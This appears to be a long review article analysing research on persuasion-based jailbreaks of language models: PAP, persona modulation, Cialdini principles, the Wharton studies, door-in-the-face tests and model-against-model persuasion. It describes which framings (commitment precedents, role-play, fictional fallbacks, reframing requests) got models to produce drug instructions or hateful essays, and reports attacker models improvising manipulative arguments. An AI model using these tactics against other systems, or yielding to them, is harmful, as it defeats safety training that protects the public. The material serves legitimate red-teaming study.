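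These experiments don't show whether the prompts would work on people, which Zeng and colleagues list as an open question. They nevertheless suggest that all jailbreaks may be a form of persuasion, even GCG's gibberish suffixes, partly because their defences against PAP also stopped GCG. That stretches the analogy too far. A system prompt that makes a model more cautious may well protect it from several unrelated attacks, and a theory of persuasion that covers strings no person could understand has little to do with social science.

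### Are more capable models easier to persuade?

Zeng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 complied sooner than GPT-3.5. They suggest that a more capable model understands persuasion better and is therefore more vulnerable to it. If so, refusals would weaken as models improve, unless developers intervened.

The evidence for this is thin. After three trials, the attack success rate was 88% on GPT-4 and 86% on GPT-3.5, a difference of one request out of 50. After ten trials, the attacks succeeded on one more request with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4. The rate was also higher on GPT-4 after the first trial, but in *HarmBench* the same two versions had identical success rates of 10.8%. Even a clear gap would be only one comparison, between two models that OpenAI may have trained to refuse in different ways.

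Larger comparisons don't support the claim either. Mazeika and colleagues tested six families of models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found no relation between size and resistance within families, but large differences between them. In a 2025 study, Panfilov and colleagues tried four attacks, including PAP, on 29 targets and found that more capable targets were generally harder to break. Success fell most steeply once the target scored higher than the attacker on a general academic test. By that rule, GPT-4 should have been harder to break than GPT-3.5 for a rewriter built on GPT-3.5.

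This doesn't quite refute Zeng and colleagues. Panfilov and colleagues used the best result from any attack on each target, so their trend is not specific to persuasion. They also used *HarmBench*'s version of PAP. More capable models tend to be newer and may have had better refusal training, so capability alone could still make a model more persuadable while training more than offsets the effect. Testing this would require giving models of different ability the same refusal training and attacking them all with the same prompts.

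### Why Claude resisted, and when it did not

None of the 6,000 persuasive prompts sent to each Claude model over the three trials succeeded. Zeng and colleagues point out that Anthropic trained Claude with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model rather than a person judges which answers are better. They suggest that this "may play a pivotal role" in Claude's resistance.

Almost any other difference between Anthropic and its competitors could explain the result equally well. Mazeika and colleagues note that Anthropic's API put filters around these models that outside researchers could not remove, so nobody outside the company could tell how much of the resistance came from training. The rewriter had also learned from prompts that worked on GPT-3.5, which presumably made it better at attacking OpenAI's models than anyone else's.

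Before this, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) had reported in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* that Claude 2 was the easiest of three models to break. Persona modulation steers the target into playing a character who would willingly comply. The study covered 43 categories of forbidden content. For each, GPT-4 wrote one question, chose five suitable characters and wrote three prompts per character. Each target answered every prompt three times, giving 1,935 answers per target. Shah and colleagues counted every answer instead of keeping the best.

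| Target | Plain question | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

The abstract and tables both give 61% for Claude 2, although one sentence in the paper swaps the figures for Claude 2 and Vicuna. Shah and colleagues had developed the method on GPT-4 and sent the same prompts to all three models, so this is prompt transfer. The prompts worked better on Claude 2 than on GPT-4, the model they were meant for.

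Part of the conflict with the PAP result comes from the questions. GPT-4 wouldn't write openly harmful ones, and its question for the category of advocating genocide was a request for thoughts on population control. A model can answer that harmlessly without refusing, so the low rates for plain questions are not evidence of refusals. Zeng and colleagues instead used requests from AdvBench, which are explicit.

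The judges also applied different criteria. Shah and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether an answer contained any harmful content related to the category, so a bigoted speech in character would count. Zeng and colleagues' criterion was a detailed answer to a harmful request. Shah and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and concluded that their judge missed a third of the harmful ones, so they regard their rates as a lower bound. Souly and colleagues found that the same judge overrated answers by 0.23 on their scale. Both findings can be right because Souly and colleagues rated how useful an answer would be to an attacker, and a hateful rant is harmful without being useful.

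The breakdown by category fits this explanation. With a persona, Claude 2 produced harmful text in 100% of answers on sexism and xenophobia, but in only 9% on malware and 9% on theft. It still did so in 49% of answers on illegal hacking, far from the zero that Zeng and colleagues measured. Milder questions and a looser judge may explain some of that 49%, but probably not all.

The rest may come from the difference between giving a model reasons and giving it a role. In an appendix to the PAP study, Zeng and colleagues combined 77 handwritten templates, most built on fictional scenes, with 50 harmful requests and sent the results to both Claude models. Of the 3,850 attempts on each model, 16 worked on Claude 1 and 376 (nearly 10%) worked on Claude 2. Claude 2 had rejected every persuasive prompt in the main test, so it seems to have been much better at resisting arguments than at resisting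 role-play. PAIR's results on Vicuna were similar, with role-play producing nearly all the jailbreaks.

AI feedback can't explain Claude 2's resistance in general, because the same training failed against personas and templates, but it might have helped against open persuasion. Testing that would require two models that differ only in whether the feedback came from people or a model. Whatever the reason, Claude models have remained relatively hard to persuade. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet refused more often than any other target.

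### Cialdini's principles on six open models

*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models, like people, differ in what persuades them. An uncensored model rewrote each of AdvBench's 520 requests once for each of Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion, and six open models received all the versions.

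The comparison is unfair because a request counted as jailbroken if any of its seven persuasive versions worked, while the plain request got only one try. If a fraction p of plain requests succeed on one try, at most a fraction 1 − (1 − p)^7 would succeed in seven tries, for requests of equal difficulty. The fourth column of the table gives this upper limit.

| Target | Plain, one try | Any of seven persuasive versions | Plain, seven tries (at most) | Strongest principle | Weakest principle |
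|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19% | 72% | 78% | Scarcity | Reciprocity |
| Llama 2 | 2% | 28% | 10% | Scarcity | Reciprocity |
| Llama 3 | 20% | 46% | 79% | Scarcity | Authority |
| Gemma 3 | 2% | 30% | 14% | Authority | Reciprocity |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | 66% | 81% | Unity | Reciprocity |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 29% | 5% | Authority | Reciprocity |

On Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, the rewritten requests succeeded more often than repetition alone could explain, so the rewriting must have helped. It is unclear whether the persuasion in it helped, because seven neutral rewordings might have worked as well. On Vicuna, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, repetition alone could explain the whole increase.

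Many of the successes were also of little use to an attacker. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues also scored the answers with Souly and colleagues' judge, and Llama 3's answers to the persuasive prompts averaged only 0.08 out of 1. Cialdini's principles don't seem especially powerful. Logical appeal, which is not one of them, did about as well alone as all seven principles together on most of the models.

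By the same scores, scarcity was the most influential principle overall, followed closely by social proof. Every model received the same texts, so the differences between models come either from the models or from chance. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues give no margins of error, so small differences in rank mean little. The difference for authority is more striking, since it ranked first on Gemma 3 and Phi-4 but last on Llama 3. However, all the principles scored so low on Llama 3 that very little separated them.

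The similarities between the models are harder to interpret. Reciprocity came last on five of the six, perhaps because a model has no use for a favour or because the rewriting model wrote poor offers. Commitment also ranked low on all six, but single messages are a poor test of it, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge about their own experiments.

The most suggestive result is that the appeals have the same order of effectiveness on Vicuna and Llama 2, except that liking and commitment trade places. Yet the persuasive prompts worked on 72% of requests for Vicuna and only 28% for Llama 2. This is only one pair of models, but like PAIR's failure to transfer from Vicuna to Llama 2, it suggests that shared pretraining may determine which appeals work best, and refusal training how often any of them work.

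## The Wharton experiments (2025 and 2026): persuasive against neutral wording on GPT, Claude and Gemini

Two studies from the Wharton School, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, tried to isolate the effect of persuasion. They paired each persuasive prompt with a control that lacked the persuasive element and measured the persuasion lift. None of the experiments described so far compared persuasive prompts with otherwise identical neutral ones. When PAIR's attacker or Zeng and colleagues' rewriter made a request more persuasive, it often changed the length, the setting and sometimes the question too. Any of these changes could have got past the refusal, so the success rates don't measure the effect of persuasion alone.

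In the first study, social proof had a higher success rate than authority but a much smaller effect, which shows that success rates can be misleading without a control. Social proof raised the share of conversations in which GPT-4o mini insulted the user by about 5 percentage points, from 90.4% with the control prompt to 95.8%. Authority raised it by about 40 points, from 31.9% to 72.4%.

### The preliminary study on GPT-4o mini

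In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. They ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of the two requests, seven persuasion principles and two wordings, or 28,000 in all. They also used GPT-4o mini to mark each answer yes or no, and checked a sample by hand.

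On average, the model complied with 33.4% of the control prompts and 72.1% of the persuasive ones.

| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, persuasive | Drug, control | Drug, persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
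| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

Compliance rose in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception was the liking principle on the drug request, where compliance with the control prompt was already too high to rise further.

In the control columns, GPT-4o mini received each request in seven wordings that were all supposed to lack persuasion, yet its compliance ranged from 2.1% to 90.4% for the insult and from 0.7% to 99.9% for the drug. Incidental wording evidently made a very large difference. If the researchers had compared every persuasive prompt with a single plain request, they would have attributed much of that difference to persuasion.

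Some of the controls are also not quite neutral. The social proof control includes a statement that few other models complied, and the authority control uses an endorsement from someone who knows nothing about AI. The lift in these pairs is the difference between an encouraging cue and a discouraging one, which may be larger than the effect of the encouraging cue alone.

When the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs, the lift fell to 28 points. Commitment was again the most reliable principle, but the order of the others changed between sets of requests.

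### 126,000 conversations with three newer models

Meincke and colleagues now label that study preliminary. Their main study, published in *PNAS* in May 2026, covers GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three ran with reasoning switched on, so they wrote out their working before answering. Newer models have since surpassed them.

All the requests were for instructions to make a regulated substance. The researchers started from US government lists, sorted the substances into types and ran a pilot on every candidate. They then drew one substance from each of six types, excluding any that the models always refused or always helped with. They ran each combination of 3 models, 6 substances, 7 principles and 2 wordings 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

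Newer models often give part of an answer, so the judge, again a language model, rated each response as a refusal, a partial answer that left out essential details, or a full answer. Two people also rated a random sample of 70 conversations, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at about 0.73, where 1 would be perfect. With so small a sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. The control also helps here because a judge that is too lenient in general would raise the rates for both persuasive and neutral wording, which would distort the lift less than the rates themselves.

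Compliance rose from 35.3% with neutral wording to 51.3% with persuasive wording. These rates include partial answers (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*), so they are not comparable with Zeng and colleagues' success rates, which counted only the most harmful grade of answer.

| Principle | Control | Persuasive | Lift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
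| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Commitment accounts for a third of the total. Without it, the average lift would be about 12 points.

The lift was positive for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and statistically significant for 19. Significance is easy to reach here, because each combination covers 6,000 conversations and a lift of about 2.5 points would be enough. The shared direction is more impressive, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models separately, yet every principle had a positive lift on all three.

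Refusal rates differed between the models behind the pooled figures. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that commitment raised the share of requests GPT-5 mini did not refuse from 32.7% to 65.8%. The pooled rates were 47% and 83%, so the other two models must have averaged about 54% and 92%. GPT-5 mini refused much more often than the others, but its increase of 33 percentage points was close to their average of about 37. For commitment at least, the increase was more consistent across providers than the success rate was.

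The effect on individual requests could be much larger. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that the unity prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% for one substance. That 60-point increase is nearly three times the average for unity.

The choice of requests matters for the same reason. Going from 35.3% to 51.3% multiplies the odds of compliance by 1.9. The same increase in odds would raise compliance from 1% to only about 2%. This is only an illustration, since commitment raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with the drug request from 0.7% to 100%. Still, the study measured persuasion on requests that models already granted about a third of the time overall, so its average effect shouldn't be applied to the requests that developers train models hardest to refuse.

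### Would plain requests have worked as well?

Compliance with the control prompts in the main study also varied, from 19% for liking to 57% for social proof, although the six substances were the same throughout. This 38-point gap is larger than the increase from any persuasion principle.

In Meincke and colleagues' published example for commitment, the control is the plain request. If their other commitment controls have the same form, the models complied with plain requests 47% of the time. Persuasive prompts using authority, liking, reciprocity or unity got less compliance. Those using scarcity or social proof got more, but so did their controls. The six types of persuasive prompt other than commitment averaged 46%, about the same as plain requests.

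The lifts still stand, since the persuasive element made the difference within each pair, as the researchers claim. But most of the prompts put the request in a small scene or other frame, and several of these frames seem to have made the models more cautious. The persuasive element then restored some or all of the compliance that the frame had reduced. Anyone who wanted answers from these models would have gained little by using most of the principles, and could have got fewer answers.

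Meincke and colleagues nevertheless conclude that well-known persuasion tactics let malicious users get round safety training without expertise, and that "the vulnerability is sociological, not technical." The evidence on commitment supports the first conclusion. For the other principles, the comparison with plain requests counts against it, much as *HarmBench* found that persuasive prompts worked hardly better than plain ones on GPT and Gemini models.

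### One pair of prompts per principle

The researchers wrote one pair of prompts for each principle and adapted it to the six substances. The 18,000 conversations per principle therefore measure that pair's effect very precisely, but they are weak evidence about other ways of expressing the same principle. Meincke and colleagues warn that effects depended heavily on how they worded each principle, and that readers should not treat the results as a ranking of principles.

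Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, they "rebel against it and do the opposite", and compliance falls sharply. The researchers had to find subtler wordings, for example by making time pressure less conspicuous. So the same principle could raise or lower compliance depending on its wording, and the published prompts use wordings that avoided the drop. The 21 positive lifts show that every principle has some wording that works on all three models, but not that a typical appeal to authority or scarcity would work.

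The later paper *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) tests whether users can pressure a model into changing an answer, rather than whether they can overcome a refusal. Its pressure statements share the same wording except for one clause, and four raters who did not know the design scored how much pressure each one applied. The wording within each Wharton pair differs more, and no comparable ratings confirm that people would find the persuasive version more persuasive.

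*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) takes 108 clearly unethical workplace requests and adds a single sentence of pressure, such as an appeal to a superior or a deadline. It adapts the sentences to each of five languages and tests 30 models, using the plain requests as the baseline. With 108 requests, its results depend much less on the peculiarities of any one request than those of the Wharton experiments, which use six substances.

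### Did models become harder to persuade?

The lift fell from 39 points in the preliminary study to 16 in the main one, but the two studies used different models, requests, wordings and scoring, any of which could explain the drop. Knowledge at Wharton presents it as good news about newer models, and Meincke and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are more resistant.

Meincke and colleagues acknowledge part of this, saying that the older study used a smaller model without reasoning and an easier request, the insult. The insult can't be the main reason, though, because the drug request alone had a lift of 38 points in the preliminary study, almost the same as the insult's 39. The drug may also have been a milder case than the six later substances, which would still support the idea that the older study used easier requests.

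A pilot in the first study suggests that the drop can be explained without progress over time. The researchers ran the same experiment on GPT-4o, a larger model from the same generation, with seven requests and seven principles. In 12 of the 49 combinations, GPT-4o always complied with the control, and in 10 it never complied with either version. In the other 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. Averaged over all 49, the increase was at most 6 percentage points. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and did not reason before answering, yet persuasion raised its compliance less than that of the reasoning models in the main study.

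The main study did not run the same prompts on the same models with reasoning switched off, so it can't show whether reasoning helps or support the researchers' suggestion that the susceptibility lies beneath explicit reasoning, in patterns absorbed during training. Some of their observations suggest otherwise. In the liking condition, one model's written reasoning included the remark "The user is trying to butter me up". If noticing a tactic can make a model refuse, then reasoning sometimes interferes with persuasion, and the effect can't lie wholly beneath it.

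### The parahuman explanation

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman", meaning that models act as if they had human motives, such as wanting to fit in, without necessarily experiencing anything. They don't claim to know why persuasion works, but they think the most plausible explanation is that models learn the pattern from human writing, where a credential, a favour or a mention of family often comes shortly before somebody agrees to something. On this explanation, such a cue in a prompt makes the model more likely to agree, and fine-tuning on the judgements of people who prefer polite and cooperative answers strengthens the tendency.

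The parahuman account requires only correlations in text, and it explains why models from three companies respond alike, since they all learn from similar writing. But models are sensitive to all kinds of wording, and persuasive wording may be nothing special. This alternative explanation fits the large differences between the controls well, while the parahuman account does not predict them. Evidence favouring the parahuman account over this alternative would have to show that models respond to persuasion in specifically human ways.

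Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if it reads that a survey of people recommended it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. This fits the idea that models learn from human text, which contains many surveys of people and very few of AIs. It is harder to reconcile with the stronger idea, suggested in the preliminary study, that models might act as if they wanted to fit in with other language models. However, the social-proof prompts in that study cited the behaviour of other models and raised compliance by 5 points on the insult request and 17 on the drug request. GPT-4o mini may differ from the newer models in this respect.

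Burton (2026), in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, reports that AI agents with lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests in simulated conversations, as one would expect of people. This is some related evidence on authority, though an assigned rank is different from a famous name.

The size of the effects is harder to reconcile with human psychology. Meincke and colleagues observe that the increases in compliance in the preliminary study were about ten times larger than effects in typical social-science experiments. Changing who had endorsed the drug request raised compliance from 4.7% to 95.2%. People also defer to experts, but we would think something was wrong with a person whose behavior changed that much because of a name. Persuasion may therefore raise compliance in models and people for quite different reasons.

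The backlash against obvious tactics is the most human-looking result. People also resist persuasion once they see through it, and no one would expect this of models that were simply sensitive to wording. However, developers train models to be suspicious of manipulation, and a model that had learned to treat flattery before a dangerous request as a warning sign would behave the same way. It is also unclear how often the backlash happened, because the researchers mention it without publishing rates.

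### Commitment, or a precedent in the conversation?

Commitment had the largest effect in both studies, but it also has the most obvious alternative explanation. In this condition, the conversation opens with an easier request of the same kind and a full answer to it, followed by the real request. A person might then comply to stay consistent, whereas a model might comply because the conversation now contains an example of an assistant answering this sort of question, and language models continue patterns. Jordan describes the earlier compliance as scripted, so the model under test did not produce the first answer itself.

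Psychologists have had the same argument over another experiment. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) summarise how GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then shifted its stated opinion of him in the same direction. The shift was larger when GPT-4o had an apparent choice of which essay to write. They compare this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that leads people to change their opinions to match their actions. Cummins and colleagues object in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that the essay affects GPT-4o's opinion whoever wrote it. They argue that the model is responding to the content of its prompt, not to having written the essay.

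Lehr concedes part of this in Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025). Positive text about Putin should make later text more positive because of how models predict words, but Lehr argues that this can't explain why the effect was so much larger when the model was given an apparent choice. The reply to Cummins and colleagues also presents new data against their evidence on authorship. The dispute suggests a control that the Wharton studies lack, though it isn't about those studies. Researchers could show the model the same earlier answer but attribute it to somebody else.

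The reciprocity prompts happen to come close to that control. In the published examples, the user gives the model, as a favour, instructions for the same easier substance that the commitment prompt asks about. Both the control and persuasive versions do this. Compliance was 24% for the control version and 31% for the persuasive one, compared with 83% for commitment and 47% for plain requests. The prompts differ in other ways, so this only suggests that related material is not enough by itself, and that it matters whether the material appears as the assistant's own answer.

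A model can be consistent in this way without any wish to be. In a new conversation, its only record of its past conduct is the text in front of it, so a scripted answer can work as well as a real one. For such a system, keeping a commitment may be the same as continuing a pattern.

### An independent test with refused requests

Jordan's experiment is the closest to an outside replication, and its results are less clear-cut. It tests door-in-the-face, a technique that Cialdini and colleagues studied in 1975. The persuader makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. In the original experiment, 50% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller. Psychologists often explain this by reciprocity, in which the other person feels obliged to match the persuader's concession.

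Jordan had language models, mainly GPT-5.6, write questions from a template and kept 60 of them. Each asks for one unfavourable opinion about a class of institutions, such as airlines. Models often decline these questions, though an answer would do little harm. Nine models received each question ten times in each condition: alone, after a harmless factual question on the same topic, and after a much more extreme version that the model was expected to refuse. An answer counted as compliance only if two judge models from other companies both classified it that way.

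| Target | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the extreme version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
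| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The technique worked on four Claude models and backfired on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small changes on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. Three of these models were also in the Wharton study, where every principle raised compliance on all three, but none of them showed a reliable gain here. Jordan concludes that "human influence techniques port to language models one model family at a time."

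The questions are all of one type, so this conclusion may be too broad. The result is still a direct counterexample to the view that models in general respond to the classic techniques as people do. Suspicion doesn't seem to explain the backfiring, since none of the 5,400 replies in this condition mentioned a persuasion tactic, though the models could have detected one without mentioning it.

The middle column shows that a harmless first question on a related topic lowered compliance on all nine models, by 18 points on average. This is evidence against explaining the commitment result as the effect of any friendly exchange on a related topic. On GPT-5 mini, the harmless question cut compliance from 46% to 11.5%, while Wharton's commitment prompts doubled the rate on the same version of the model. Wharton's prompts may have worked because the first request was of the same kind as the second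 and so set a precedent for answering. This would fit Jordan's explanation that a model tends to continue the policy expressed in its previous reply.

In a second test, Jordan used questions from public collections that each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Most asked for something usable, such as instructions or a text to send. Retreating from a larger request produced no significant gain on any of the six models in this test. Opus 5, which had gained 36.5 points on the opinion questions, fell by 13.3 points.

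Changing what the request asked for was far more effective. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused a request for usable content, and used a model to rewrite each one as a request for an explanation of the same topic, without adding social pressure. In 263 cases, the tested model answered the rewritten request on all four tries. Zeng and colleagues' rewriter made a similar change to its request about fraud. Experiments that don't hold the requested content fixed will count such changes as persuasion.

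## Language models set to persuade other language models (2025 and 2026)

Since 2025, several groups have put two models into one continuing conversation, in which the target can see everything that both have said. The Wharton researchers had sent the same prewritten prompts to every model. PAIR's attacker adjusts to the target's answers, as a human manipulator does, but its target sees each prompt alone.

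The attacker improvises each of these conversations, so the experiments measure method transfer. Nobody replayed a successful conversation on a second model, which would have tested prompt transfer. Nobody compared persuasive messages with matched neutral ones, so the success rates may include successes that the same number of ordinary requests would also have produced.

### Four reasoning models against nine targets

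Thilo Hagendorff, Erik Derner and Nuria Oliver released *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* in August 2025, and *Nature Communications* published it in February 2026. They used four reasoning models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 3 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The nine targets included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three.

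The researchers used 70 harmful requests on seven subjects, including cybercrime, weapons and self-harm. The attacker's instructions contained the request, a list of suggested tactics and advice on handling refusals. The target saw only the attacker's messages. Each of the four attackers had a ten-turn conversation with each of the nine targets about every request, which produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 answers.

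Three judge models scored each answer for harm from 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged the scores. A 5 means guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. The scale measures detail more than how serious the harm is, so detailed instructions for picking a lock, one of the requests, could score a 5. Grok 3 wrote the requests and was also a target and a judge, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was an attacker, a target and a judge. This overlap is less of a concern than it might be because the judges' average scores agreed very closely with the researchers' own on a sample of 100 answers.

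A request counted as jailbroken if any answer to it reached the top score. By this count the attackers succeeded with 68 of the 70 requests, which gives the 97% in the abstract. That figure pools 36 pairs of models and up to 360 answers per request, so it is nearly useless to somebody who wants to know about one model. The rates for single targets are more informative, though each still pools four attackers and 40 answers per request. These are the rates for seven of the nine:

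| Target | Requests that reached the top score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Claude's 3% is two requests out of 70, so the true rate could be as high as about 10%, but the gap between Claude and the next most resistant model is far too large to be due to chance.

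The attackers differed almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer from at least one target for 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini for 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71% and Qwen3 235B for only 13%. Qwen failed mainly because it often told the target what it was planning and sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak, rather than because its arguments were weak. DeepSeek-R1 had a milder version of this problem and sometimes backed out on ethical grounds after it had succeeded. An attacker's success rate therefore depends on whether it stays in role as well as on how persuasive it is.

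### Three controls

Hagendorff and colleagues also sent each request directly to each target. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most top-scoring answers, three out of 70, and average harm across the targets was below 0.5. The models therefore usually refused the plain requests, but each request got only one direct try, compared with 40 answers in conversation. If 40 direct tries were independent and each succeeded at DeepSeek-V3's rate, at least one would succeed for 83% of requests, close to the 90% it reached in conversation. In practice, though, the same few easy requests would probably keep succeeding.

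A second control answers this objection better. The researchers gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, and also let it attack for ten turns. Only four of 900 answers reached the top score, so ten turns are evidently not enough unless the attacker uses them well.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential to a good attacker. Their evidence is limited, because they tested only one non-reasoning attacker, DeepSeek-V3, and it drew more harmful answers on average than Qwen3 235B, which does reason (0.89 against 0.55).

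In the third control, the attacker's instructions contained only a brief order to jailbreak the target, with no suggested tactics, and the attack appeared not to work. This undercuts the word "autonomous" in the title, because people supplied the social engineering tactics and the models mostly kept to that list. Flattery or rapport-building appeared in about 85% of the attackers' messages, and educational and hypothetical framings in about two thirds each. These figures don't show which tactics worked. In the Wharton experiments, where liking had its own control, it raised compliance by only 7 points.

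### Three models persuading one another

In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 each attack the other two and a second copy of itself. The attacker had five turns to get the target to write a persuasive essay for a false or hateful position, such as that the earth is flat or that the Holocaust did not happen. They ran each of the nine pairings ten times on each of six topics, for a total of 540 conversations.

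The attacker's short instructions were to bring a new argument each turn and, if the target kept refusing, to recast the essay as the words of a fictional character. Qwen3.5-397B judged the transcripts and counted a conversation as a success if any of the five replies contained an essay for the false side, even if the target later took it back.

| Attacker | Against Opus 4.7 | Against Qwen3.5 | Against Grok 4.20 | Average |
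|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 65% | 40% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5 | 58% | 28% | 15% | 34% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30% | 5% | 0% | 12% |
| Average | 51% | 24% | 11% | 29% |

The attackers ranked in the same order against every target, and the targets ranked in the same order for every attacker. Opus was both the best attacker and the easiest target, which does not fit Panfilov and colleagues' finding that more capable models are generally better attackers and harder targets.

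The topic mattered as much as the pairing. The next table counts the essays that each target wrote in 30 conversations per topic.

| Topic | Opus 4.7 | Qwen3.5 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creationism | 30 | 17 | 6 |
| Flat earth | 24 | 18 | 7 |
| Climate change denial | 22 | 8 | 1 |
| Vaccines as unsafe | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Racial differences in intelligence | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Holocaust denial | 0 | 0 | 1 |

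The targets wrote one Holocaust-denial essay in 90 conversations, but they were tested slightly less than that total suggests. Qwen, the attacker in a third of the conversations, never asked for the essay in its opening message. Even so, the one essay came from a conversation that Qwen led. Opus and Grok asked for it in about 55 opening messages between them and got no essays. That is good evidence of resistance, though it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%.

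Nogueira and colleagues note that Opus, as an attacker, came up with two arguments that its instructions didn't mention. It claimed that other AI systems grant such requests, which is an appeal to social proof, and it argued that refusing keeps knowledge from people. It is unclear whether these arguments helped. One of the two printed examples comes from Opus's ten attempts to get Qwen to write the essay on race, all of which failed.

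### Why the attacker's identity mattered and its size did not

In a further test, Nogueira and colleagues kept Qwen3.5-397B as the target and changed the attacker. Qwen3.5 models with 4, 35 and 397 billion parameters got 16, 16 and 17 essays in 60 conversations. Opus got 24, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the previous generation, got six.

The attackers' willingness to make the request explains part of this. A classifier checked whether each attacker asked for the essay in its first message. Grok always did, Opus did 97% of the time, and the three Qwen3.5 models did only 69% to 78% of the time. All three Qwen3.5 models, regardless of size, refused to ask for Holocaust denial. They come from the same training pipeline and seem to have learned the same refusals, which greater ability would not overcome.

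The attacker's task was also easy. The ability to follow a five-step plan and switch to fiction when told to may be most of what an attacker needs, and a model with 4 billion parameters has it. Grok's results fit this explanation. It was the most willing attacker but by far the least successful, and Nogueira and colleagues observe that it rarely used the fictional fallback and tended to get stuck after refusals. Opus and Qwen used the fallback reliably. The biggest difference in success between attackers may therefore be due to whether they followed one suggestion in their instructions.

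The differences between the better attackers may not be real. Opus's lead over the largest Qwen could easily be chance, both in this test (24 essays to 17) and in the main grid (73 to 61 out of 180). Grok's and Qwen2.5's low scores are less likely to be chance. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that the attacker's general capability drives its success, but the similar scores across the Qwen3.5 family are evidence against that, at least for this task.

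Panfilov and colleagues have much stronger evidence that capability matters. They first fine-tuned 22 attacker models to remove their refusals, so an unwilling attacker could not be mistaken for an incompetent one. Average success then rose almost in a straight line with the attacker's score on a broad academic test. They also fitted a formula for a given attacker and target:

logit(success) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79,

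where a and t are the two models' test scores as fractions and logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). Success here means the share of requests for which at least one of up to 25 attempts worked, using the best of four attack programs. If attacker and target have equal scores, the formula predicts 31%. An attacker that scores 60% should succeed on 65% of requests against a target that scores 40%, and with the scores reversed the prediction drops to 10%.

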